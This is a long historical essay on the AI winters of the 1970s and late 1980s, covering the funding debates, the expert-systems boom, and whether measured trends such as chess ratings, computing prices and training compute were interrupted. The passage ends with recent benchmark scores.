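In predicting dates for AI, Kurzweil assumes that money and researchers will keep coming into the field. The usual history of AI includes two winters, periods when funding and the number of researchers fell sharply. The first was in the mid-1970s, and a longer one began in the late 1980s. Historians agree that the late-1980s slump happened, at least in the United States and Britain, but Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues that the 1970s winter never did.

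The phrase "AI winter" became known through a panel discussion at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the discussion by describing a worst case for five years later. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large AI programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would collapse because its driverless vehicles didn't work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers, would fail, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and big companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurry to rename their projects.

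McDermott said that some people already called this the "AI Winter". The term was a play on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from a nuclear war would block out the sun and cool the Earth. He thought neither the worst case nor a milder version was very likely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

His Yale colleague Roger Schank was more worried and described how a collapse might start. Companies such as Exxon, Xerox and Hewlett-Packard were setting up AI groups, but there weren't enough trained researchers to staff them, and many of the recruits had only read a book on the subject. When these groups disappointed their employers, Schank argued, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, and research would lose its funding too. Someone from DARPA had told him the agency had more research money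 than there were researchers to spend it on.

Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, was calmer. He considered several outcomes, including uninterrupted growth, a shakeout, and a return to the conditions of four or five years earlier. He expected government funding to continue, because it is hard to start but tends to last.

### Four things that can fall

McDermott's scenario combines several kinds of decline that need not happen together:

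- Public funding can fall, when governments cut research grants and programmes.
- Commercial activity can fall, when sales drop, investors leave and companies close their AI groups.
- The research community can shrink, when fewer people study AI, work on it or attend its conferences.
- Progress can slow, when AI systems stop improving as fast as they did.

These also happen at different speeds. Investors can abandon a start-up within months, while a research grant usually runs for several years and a professor with tenure may stay for decades. Systems can fail to improve while money is plentiful, and they can keep improving after it falls if computers get cheaper or a small group has a good idea.

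Anyone extrapolating AI capability needs to know how fast it improved, but most of the evidence about the winters concerns money and people. A fall in funding is weak evidence that capability stalled unless someone also measured what the systems could do.

### The standard account of the 1970s

A 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the two major winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93. It also lists smaller episodes, beginning with the failure of machine translation in 1966. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives similar dates and says the earlier winter came when logic, the basis of most AI programs, proved inadequate for the richness of real problems.

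Researchers had promised too much. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Programs of the time typically searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten choices at each step, five steps give 100,000 sequences and ten steps give 10 billion. In the 1970s researchers found that many of AI's central problems belonged to a class that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in every case. A program could therefore do well on a small demonstration and still be useless on a full-sized problem.

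The field was also vulnerable because its money came from few sources. AI's growth depended largely on public investment, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and most US federal support came from the Pentagon. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, calls ARPA, as DARPA was originally known, the primary funder of AI research through the field's first two booms. ARPA awarded its AI money without formal competitive review, mostly to MIT and Stanford, so a policy change at that one agency could do great damage.

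Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966, a scientific panel called ALPAC, sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning assessment of the work. The US government had spent about $20 million on it over a decade, and most of the funding then ended. The collapse was limited to one application, and it came in the middle of what people usually describe as a golden age for AI.

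Three years later, the MIT researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network. The best-known example was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt had built with military funding in the late 1950s. It took an image from a 400-pixel camera, passed it through 512 adjustable weights and produced eight outputs. Training changed the weights to make the outputs match a set of examples.

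Minsky and Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights can't recognise certain patterns, however long it trains. The simplest case is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the unit multiplies the inputs by weights w1 and w2 and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold θ. It must then satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs at 0, the output is 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
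- With only the first input at 1, the output is 1, so w1 > θ.
- With only the second input at 1, the output is 1, so w2 > θ.
- With both inputs at 1, the output is 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

Adding a layer between the inputs and the output removes the limitation, but no practical method for training that layer was widely known until 1986. In the meantime, neural networks almost disappeared from mainstream AI. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, on the grounds that nobody had succeeded with networks that started out random.

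The book fits oddly into a history of AI winters, though, because Minsky ran one of the best-funded AI laboratories in the world and favoured a rival method, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. The decline of neural networks left that method dominant, so AI narrowed rather than declining as a whole. Even the narrowing was less complete than the textbooks imply. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how related work continued in engineering departments under names such as pattern recognition.

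The British case fits the idea of a winter better. In 1973 the Science Research Council published an assessment of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists understand the brain, but he opposed funding for ambitious projects meant to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence. The standard account blames him for the collapse of British support for AI that followed.

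Haigh adds that the council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. The damage was serious because this was the country's most important AI centre. But the council seems to have decided to stop funding it before Lighthill made his assessment, so his verdict is poor evidence of what impartial judges thought of AI at the time.

Accounts of the winter often suggest that Lighthill made American funders more sceptical too, but American laboratories lost money partly because of a political change unrelated to AI. In the same year, Congress barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose, in every field the agency supported. After Vietnam, members of Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research. DARPA was also disappointed with some AI projects, including work on speech understanding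 at Carnegie Mellon, where it cancelled a grant that histories usually put at $3 million a year.

### Haigh's case against a winter in the 1970s

The $20 million for translation and the $3 million a year for speech are figures for single projects. They don't measure total spending on AI, which may not have fallen, since other projects or agencies may have gained. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh uses the membership of SIGART as evidence about the whole field. SIGART is the AI group within the ACM, the main American computing society.

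SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's assessment came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what people regard as the winter's worst years, it had 3,500. Membership therefore grew by about 19 per cent a year before 1973 and about 23 per cent a year afterwards. Total ACM membership rose by less than half between 1969 and 1978. In 1978 one ACM member in 11 belonged to SIGART, which implies a share below one in 40 in 1969.

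Other signs point the same way. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. In Google's Ngram viewer, which counts how often phrases occur in a large collection of English text, "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Use of the phrase had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when funding was generous.

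Haigh thinks the idea of a winter took hold because historians focused on a few elite laboratories. DARPA's cuts fell hardest on those laboratories, and their researchers were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many more universities, and to countries where DARPA's decisions mattered less.

The argument is persuasive about interest in AI, but membership is a doubtful guide to funding. Joining a society cost far less than employing a researcher and buying a large computer in 1975. SIGART's bulletin later described American AI research as a few highly visible sites, many small groups, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. A member from another field counted the same as a full-time researcher at MIT.

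Growth in total membership could hide deep cuts at the big laboratories, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 240 of the 1,241 members in 1973 worked in these laboratories, which did the most expensive research, and that budget cuts reduced that number to 120. Total membership would still have almost tripled, to 3,500, if the number of other members had risen from about 1,000 to 3,380.

The comparison with the ACM may also overstate AI's rise in popularity. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns. That is about 20 per cent growth a year, close to SIGART's average of 21 per cent between 1969 and 1978. By this measure, interest in AI grew roughly in line with the number of people entering computing, which still isn't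 a winter but doesn't show that AI was becoming more popular among them either.

Haigh doesn't claim to have disproved that funding was cut. He allows that researchers at the most visible sites may have suffered, and he calls the membership figures a first step in the analysis. At the 1984 panel, McDermott found unease about excessive expectations among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. Memories of leaner times could explain this unease, although he didn't give that as the reason.

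The evidence therefore supports a funding crisis at several leading American laboratories and a broader one in Britain, while the number of people interested in AI kept growing. If an AI winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the 1970s don't qualify. Showing that funding fell across the field would require yearly totals for all the agencies and countries that paid for AI. Responsibility for basic research was moving to the National Science Foundation at the time, so part of a cut at DARPA may have been a transfer.

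### How expert systems created a boom

The boom of the early 1980s depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions with rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude this". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who did the most to promote them, had started with a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. His group then built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. An expert system keeps its rules separate from its inference engine, the part that applies them. The group removed the medical rules from Mycin, which left an empty "shell" that could in principle hold the rules of any profession.

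To fill the shells, specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, wrote down rules and ran test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that led to it and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match an expert's judgement.

The best advertisement was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and would work. The first version of XCON did this with 480 rules. By DEC's own account, XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. XCON worked on real orders, and few earlier AI programs had been put to practical use.

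Its success drew private money. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use, and new companies sold shells, advice and specialized computers. Peter Hart, who founded one of these companies, recalled that about one new company appeared each week.

Governments also funded AI out of national rivalry. Japan launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983, and Britain and Europe started their own programmes.

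Companies and governments encouraged each other's spending, since each could point to the other's projects as a sign that the technology mattered. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* reports that about 5,100 people came to AAAI's 1986 conference, where 110 exhibitors filled 80,000 square feet. Buchanan (2005), who became AAAI's secretary-treasurer in 1986, recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the boom also made the organisation a good deal of money.

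### Why the boom ended

The main problem was keeping the rules up to date. Every new product or regulation could make some of them wrong, and a new rule could conflict with an old one. With 480 rules there are about 115,000 pairs that might conflict, and with 4,800 there are about 11.5 million. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, but someone has to know which ones aren't. Companies had bought expert systems to do without scarce experts, but they needed a new kind of expert to run them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

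This was probably still a bargain for DEC. If each of the 59 cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, well below the $40 million that DEC said it was saving. But most of the companies that hoped to copy DEC were too small to benefit in the same way. A company with a hundredth of DEC's savings could have afforded only four such people before the system lost money. The boom had also raised the wages of AI specialists, so upkeep was most expensive just when many companies were trying expert systems for the first time.

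Expert systems had technical weaknesses too. They were brittle at the edge of what their rules covered, had no common sense and couldn't learn. And they often automated the wrong part of a job. As Senator points out, doctors spend little of their time on diagnosis, so even an excellent diagnostic program wouldn't save them much work.

Companies that sold empty shells also left customers with most of the cost of an expert system, which lay in collecting the knowledge, so customers wanted finished products for their own industries instead. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold academic ideas that start-ups turned into software. But ordinary companies could use a database without a team of scarce specialists, and the database company Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

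Makers of Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Lisp was the language that most AI researchers used, and companies such as Symbolics built expensive workstations to run it quickly. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers, so they could spread development costs over more machines. If a new design costs $50 million, it adds $10,000 to the price of each machine when a company sells 5,000 of them, but only $100 when it sells 500,000. General-purpose machines overtook the specialised ones at a much lower price, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Part of the AI industry therefore failed because computing in general was improving so fast, the same trend that Kurzweil expected to bring about AI.

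In planning its programme, DARPA assumed that existing methods in vision, language and expert systems were nearly ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers. Its work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed and the federal budget was tightening. At the end of 1987, little more than three years after Ohlander said that funding was likely to continue, the agency gave up its flagship project to build a driverless land vehicle. It then moved its computing research towards high-performance numerical computing.

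Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was happening "just as described" at the 1984 panel. The table compares McDermott's scenario with what happened.

| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work | DARPA abandoned the vehicle in 1987 and shifted its money to other computing research |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing | The project fell short of its main aims but ran for its planned ten years, and the government stayed in computing |
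| Every start-up fails | Sales slumped, but the four best-known tool companies all survived into the late 1990s or beyond |
| Big companies lose interest | Many internal groups lost support or changed their names, while DEC kept its systems running |
| Nobody can get money for AI | American and British researchers found grants harder to get, but they did not disappear |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, and rule-based programs became "business logic" |

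The direction of change matched the worst case in almost every row, but the scale was smaller. Events were closer to the milder version, which McDermott also thought unlikely.

Much of the technology also survived under other names. Oracle and other database companies built rule-processing into their products, and rule-based automation became central to network security. A company that used these tools in 1995 was using methods from the expert-systems boom, though it probably wouldn't have called them AI.

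### How deep the slump was, and how long it lasted

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

Other measures give different dates.

| Measure | High point | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined conference attendance | 1986 | Around 1999 | Early 2010s |
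| Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English text | 1980s | Below a third of its peak in 2010, and still falling | After 2010 |
| Turing Awards, computer science's highest honour, for AI | 1994, when two researchers shared it | None from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |

All three measures suggest a much longer slump than Wikipedia's 1987–93. Those dates fit the collapse of the market and of DARPA's programme better than they fit the field's recovery. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that between 1993 and 1995 people in AI were still worrying about a winter.

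The long dates should be treated with some caution, however. Attendance at the 1986 peak included exhibitors, customers and investors who had come for the trade show. Their departure would have lowered attendance even if every researcher had kept coming, so the fall partly measures the collapse of the business. Awards often come decades after the work they recognize, so a gap in awards reflects what committees thought of AI's past achievements more than what researchers were doing at the time.

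Continuous attendance figures are also hard to construct. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) charts attendance at large conferences back to 1984, but IJCAI met only every other year until 2014, so the report fills each missing year with the average of the years on either side. It also counts a conference as large only if it had more than 3,000 attendees in 2019, which excludes any that were large in the 1980s and later shrank below that size or closed.

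The choice of conference matters even more. IJCAI drew about 5,000 people in 1987 and 3,015 in 2019, so its attendance alone would suggest that AI had never recovered. The leading neural-network conference, now called NeurIPS, began in 1987, the year after the peak. It was expected to draw 13,500 people in 2019, after growing more than eightfold in seven years. Many of its researchers had preferred to call their work machine learning, partly because the slump had given AI a bad name. Measures that rely on the label "artificial intelligence" therefore exaggerate how far research on intelligent machines declined.

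Universities changed less than businesses. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most. But AI was becoming a more secure part of teaching. In 1991, in the middle of the slump, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society made AI and robotics one of the ten areas that every computer science student should cover. They recommended only nine hours of lectures on it, but that was as many as they recommended for databases.

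South Korea is a counterexample to the idea of a worldwide winter. AI publications and funding there rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to research by Youjung Shin that Haigh cites. Korean researchers faced the same technical limits as Americans, so those limits alone can't explain why American funding fell. Local expectations, politics and budgets must also have mattered. South Korea was a small part of world AI research and was building up from a low base, so its growth couldn't have offset the American decline. But most histories of AI in English cover little beyond the United States and Britain, so there may have been other exceptions.

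## Which trends the winters interrupted

The winters are the most common historical argument against extrapolating AI progress. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a simple version: people have over-hyped AI repeatedly, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Applied to trends, the argument goes like this:

1. AI once showed a strong upward trend, which experts extrapolated.
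2. Progress then stopped for years.
3. Nothing in the trend had given any warning.
4. Today's trends therefore deserve little trust.

The AI winters are evidence against extrapolating AI progress only if the quantity that stopped growing was the one experts had extrapolated. If grants fell while programs kept improving, the winters are a reason to distrust forecasts of grants rather than forecasts of what programs can do.

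### What Simon extrapolated

The usual example of a failed extrapolation is Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, adds that Simon expected them to match the brain's problem-solving within ten years.

Simon was wrong that machines would be technically capable of doing every job, but his forecast was a little less extreme than it sounds. As Muehlhauser points out, he thought people would keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage was smallest, such as work on rough ground or face-to-face service, because automating them would not pay.

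Simon doesn't seem to have extrapolated from a trend. By 1960 he and his colleagues had written a few programs that proved theorems or solved puzzles. The programs did different tasks and had no score in common, so there was no trend to extrapolate. He reasoned that if machines could already do some things that require thought, they would soon do the rest.

Other early forecasters were guessing too. In 1959 I. J. Good put a useful artificial brain about 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994. He compared the task to evolution and reasoned that getting from a lizard's intelligence to a baby's would be fairly easy. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) cited a more cautious judgement from an Air Force study group, which expected machines to do little militarily important thinking by themselves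 before 1980.

Not everyone in the field shared Simon's optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

Forecasters started to use measured trends in the 1970s. Muehlhauser mentions a search for published predictions of human-level AI that found only three between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power. Moravec recalls his first attempt at a forecast, in 1974, in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). A transistor had cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970, and he estimated that the brain does about a trillion operations a second. A million of Intel's new single-chip computers might match that, so he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme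 could succeed in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

Transistors kept getting cheaper, but nobody paid for the project. It would probably have failed anyway, because Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, and nobody had the software. By the mid-1980s he had given up on a crash programme and was instead forecasting when ordinary buyers could afford the hardware. He expected $10,000 to buy 10 trillion operations a second by 2020 or 2030. At 2023 prices, $10,000 bought about 330 trillion on an H100 chip. Those are simple 16-bit operations, so the comparison makes the chip look better than it should, but a hardware forecast made just before the deepest AI winter turned out to be, if anything, too cautious.

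### Chess ratings through both winters

The price of computing, which Moravec was extrapolating, kept falling through both AI winters. Nordhaus's figures show a slower fall between 1975 and 1985, but AI researchers and companies bought far too few computers to have caused the slowdown. The price then fell faster than ever between 1985 and 1995, when the AI business was collapsing.

Cheaper computing doesn't prove that AI programs were getting better, though. For that, chess provides the best record. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, explains that every tournament player has a numerical rating, which can measure a machine's progress as well. Under the usual formula, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

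1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, or 76 per cent with a 200-point lead.

Neither winter interrupted the improvement of chess programs. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) charts the rating of the best programs from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He describes the rise as steady. It averaged 46 points a year, so the best program would typically have scored 76 per cent against the best of about four years earlier.

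Chess also shows how much a measured trend can improve on a guess. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. His prediction, which would have required a gain of about 190 rating points a year, was thirty years early. Anyone who waited for a decade of ratings and extrapolated from them would have seen that ten years was much too short.

### Speech, handwriting and changes of name

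Speech recognition has no comparable score that covers both winters. From the late 1980s, DARPA regularly tested how many words each system got wrong. Once systems did well, it moved to harder material, from a 1,000-word vocabulary to newspaper text and then to ordinary telephone conversations. Error rates fell on each task but jumped at each change, so they don't form one continuous series.

The milestones still show progress. In the 1970s a group at IBM stopped trying to write the rules of language and instead calculated which word was most likely to come next. They found much of the text they needed in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In 1992 a Carnegie Mellon system understood any English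 speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. By the end of the 1990s people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.

IBM didn't consider this AI, according to Haigh's account in *Communications of the ACM*. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* lists "informatics" among the labels other researchers adopted.

Neural networks came back in much the same way, largely outside the leading AI laboratories. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjusts every weight slightly. Bell Labs used it to train networks to recognise handwritten digits, at first with data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 its system went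 into commercial machines that read cheques. Developers still use backpropagation to train language models.

A defender of the argument from winters can reply that these are the wrong tasks. Simon had promised general intelligence, and programs that reasoned with symbols did not get much closer to it. One historian Muehlhauser quotes thought an intelligent machine looked no nearer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier. There is also a selection effect, since people keep long records of tasks on which progress continues. Both points are fair, but nobody had measured general intelligence before the winters either, so the lack of progress disappointed people's hopes without interrupting a measured trend.

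### Moravec's big freeze

Moravec explained the disappointing decades differently. He argued that AI had little chance to benefit from cheaper computing, because from 1960 to 1990 researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. The table gives his figures for the computers AI researchers typically used.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
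| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | About a million dollars | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1994 | Workstation | Roughly stable after 1990 | 30 |
| 1998 | Workstation | Roughly stable | 500 |
| 2000 | Workstation | Roughly stable | 1,000 |

The speed available to a program is the price-performance of computing multiplied by the money spent on the machine. If price-performance rises a thousandfold while spending per machine falls to a thousandth, the speed stays the same. Moravec's slide *AI's Sudden Boil* puts this speed at almost exactly 1 MIPS for thirty years, a level he considered below the brainpower of an insect.

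(Moravec also wrote that computing in general improved a hundred-thousandfold in this period, well above the thousandfold or so that his machine prices suggest. Inflation and the slower speed of the earliest machines explain part of the difference.)

In exchange, researchers who had shared one large computer with a whole department eventually each had their own machine, and many more people could join the field. But money was also short, and some leading figures didn't think they needed more speed. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed a theoretical breakthrough.

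The dates of the freeze don't match those of the winters. The freeze began in the optimistic 1960s and lasted through the expert-systems boom, when the extra money went to new research groups. It ended around 1990, in the middle of the slump. The computing available to a typical AI program grew a thousandfold over the next ten years, while conference attendance was falling.

Moravec thought the results came quickly. Mobile robots that couldn't reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across the country in the 1990s. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

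Chess was the one well-known branch of AI that kept getting more computing power, because companies such as IBM, Cray and AT&T lent their fastest machines for the publicity or built special chips. Chess programs kept improving for forty years. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would have needed 3 million MIPS to do the same. The programs' improvement fits his theory, although chess, unlike many other problems, also has fixed rules and rewards searching through more moves.

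### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to anyone in AI. If it depended on the typical researcher's computer, Hanson pointed out, funders could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the best computer, Moravec should have charted that one instead.

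Moravec answered that AI researchers had never been able to afford a real supercomputer. A few laboratories did get a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but it was hard to use. When he tried to run his own robot program on one in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his workstation.

Moravec also worked out what Hanson's proposal would achieve. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and have a workstation that costs the same, that human-level AI needs a million times the power of that workstation, and that computing halves in price every year. The workstations would then be powerful enough in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million of computing each would have enough power in year 14. This second plan leaves almost half the original budget unspent, and spending the rest on computing would save about another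 year. He doubted that ten people could make all the needed discoveries in that time, because discoveries depend partly on luck and a larger group has more chances to be lucky.

This reply is sensible but weakens his theory. If the number of researchers also matters, then spreading the money over many cheap machines had benefits, and the thirty years of the freeze weren't simply wasted. Hanson added that if adding researchers had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

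Chess roughly shows how much the choice of machine matters. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the Swedish list of chess computers starts in 1984 with a commercial machine rated 1,631. A straight line between the first and last ratings in Moravec's chart passes through about 2,100 in that year. Ratings from different sources don't match exactly, but the gap amounts to about ten years of progress.

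Hanson also questioned whether computing was the obstacle at all. Many AI researchers had avoided vision and speech because these obviously needed fast machines. They worked instead on problems they thought were hard because a program had to know so much, and faster computers wouldn't supply that knowledge. In the same exchange, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch similarly pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and little came of it.

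Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by studying only conscious reasoning. In his view, most intelligence is unconscious and needs vast amounts of both computing power and knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on whether the knowledge would become available as fast as the hardware, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but still thought computing power determined the rate of progress.

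Later chess programs support both of them. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern program Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. That computer ran at roughly 70 MIPS, about one forty-thousandth of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. Better software could therefore have replaced almost all of Deep Blue's hardware. But programmers developed that software by playing enormous numbers of test games on machines far faster than any 1994 desktop, so they needed the computing to find the knowledge. IBM's speech group also needed both. Its mainframes could learn from 100 million words only because lawyers happened to have had them typed up.

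### Training compute during the freeze

Training compute kept growing between 1960 and 1990, which is surprising if a typical AI program had the same computing power in both years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimate that training compute rose from about 3 × 10^4 operations in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010, doubling every 21 months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 120,000 from 1960 to 1990.

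The two findings are compatible because training compute depends on both the computer's speed and how long the program runs. On the fitted line, training a notable system in 1960 took about 700,000 operations, which would take less than a second at 1 MIPS. By 1990 it took about 84 billion, or 23 hours at the same speed. Early machines often needed several instructions for one arithmetical operation, so the 23 hours could become a week or more, which was still practical. Researchers could therefore keep up with the trend on a 1-MIPS machine by running programs for longer.

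They couldn't have done so indefinitely. A 1-MIPS machine would have needed more than six years to reach the 2010 level of training compute. If the freeze had lasted another twenty years, it would have broken the trend in training compute for anyone without access to a much bigger computer.

The series also rests on only 19 systems, about one every three years, so a six-year winter would contain about two of them. With so few systems, Sevilla and colleagues could only estimate the doubling time as between 17 and 29 months, and a pause of a few years could go unnoticed. They included only programs that learn, which rules out most expert systems, and chose ones that were influential or advanced the state of the art. Such systems are more likely than typical ones to have used the best machines. The data show that a few important projects kept using more computing, but not that the whole field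 did.

### The trend that broke

The AI industry's growth was one measured trend that did collapse. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes puts the industry's size at a few million dollars in 1980 and billions of dollars in 1988, so it roughly doubled every year. Extending that trend for another five years would have given an industry of tens of billions of dollars by 1993, but sales slumped instead.

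The expert systems boom of the early 1980s is the best historical case for the argument from winters, but the failed forecasts concerned revenue rather than human-level AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the period was mainly about profitable expert systems for narrow tasks.

People who knew the technology warned of problems that did not show in the sales figures. In 1984, the year of McDermott's panel, *Fortune* reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank thought expert systems relied largely on programming techniques that were 20 years old and had become practical only because computers were cheaper. There had been similar warnings in the 1960s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI's methods in 1965.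 Muehlhauser thinks a week or so of serious study at the time would probably have persuaded him of Shannon's view, though he admits this is hard to judge in hindsight.

Most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from higher spending, the kind of trend that the AI winter of the late 1980s interrupted.

### Kurzweil on the winters

Kurzweil regards the winters as changes of mood. In *The Singularity Is Near* he complained that many observers still thought the AI winter was "the end of the story" (*AI winter* quotes the passage), when thousands of AI applications were already in everyday use. He compared it with the slumps after the railway and internet booms, arguing that people expect too much too soon and are disappointed, but the technology keeps growing exponentially and eventually proves transformative.

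The record largely supports Kurzweil on computing and chess, and he was right that much of AI had become invisible because it went under other names. But a large number of applications in 2005 doesn't show that AI had improved exponentially since 1960. It is also a problem for his theory that most AI programs got no faster while the price of computing fell as he says it should. If the speed available to a typical program had doubled every two years from 1 MIPS in 1960, it would have reached about 33,000 MIPS by 1990.

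In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that we are "finally getting to the steep part of a fifty-year-old exponential trend", as quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. On this view, the trend began around 1974, and both of the commonly cited AI winters fall in its early, shallow part. But an exponential curve has no distinct shallow part, because where it seems to turn steep depends only on the scale of the chart. If AI did improve faster after 2010 than before, its growth rate changed.

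## Which curve AI capability follows now

Finding out whether AI's growth rate has changed requires a measure of capability, and different measures give different curves. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" without an interval scale, on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. AI has no such scale. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

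### Tests with a top score

Scores on a test marked from 0 to 100 per cent have to level off eventually, however fast the models improve. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, is a recent example of such a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports a best score of 0.5 per cent at its launch in March 2026, 30.2 per cent on 24 July and 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

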